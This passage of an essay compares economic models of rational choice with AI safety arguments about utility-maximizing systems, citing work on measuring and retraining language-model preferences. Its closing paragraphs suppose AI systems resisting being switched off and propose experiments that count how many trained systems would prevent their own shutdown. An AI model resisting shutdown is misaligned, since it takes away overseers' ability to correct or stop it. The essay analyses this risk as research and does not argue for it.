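| Prediction that could fail | Smokers cut down before a price rise they know about | Choices between the listed outcomes form no cycles |

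Researchers in the two fields have also revised their models in similar ways. When families did not behave as if they had one utility function, economists gave each spouse a separate one. Chawla and colleagues did much the same for a single language model.

The parallel is weaker on evidence. Stigler and Becker could not measure euphoric capital, and nobody can change a smoker's tastes as an experiment. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from the activity inside its network, and they retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The retraining result is the stronger evidence, because information about utilities can be present in a network without affecting what the model does. Both experiments partly answer Ngo's complaint that nobody could identify a system's preferences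 apart from its behavior.

Becker, however, was explaining people who already existed. The maximizer model is mainly about systems more capable than any that researchers have tested, so its defenders can dismiss a failed prediction by saying that the system wasn't capable enough. Byrnes expects a shift from language models to what he calls "brain-like AGI", and warns in *Foom & Doom 2* that many reasons for feeling good about current models are becoming less applicable. If he is right, good results for the maximizer model in today's systems are also weaker evidence about later ones. Yudkowsky's prediction is easier to test, since it concerned networks that solve many novel problems, and some networks now do.

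An argument about risk can also succeed with a weaker prediction than an economist needs. Suppose 5% of the goals that training might produce would lead a system to resist being switched off. Someone who predicts that the next system won't resist will usually be right, but a company that trains twenty such systems should expect one to resist. The company would be foolish to ignore that risk just because the theory allows both results.

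But the 5% can't come from a theory that allows every goal. In the example with the buttons, the share of goals that favored staying on was three quarters or one half, depending on whether we counted states or histories. Researchers could get a better estimate by training many systems as developers do, giving each the chance to prevent its own shutdown by making various sacrifices, and recording how many do.
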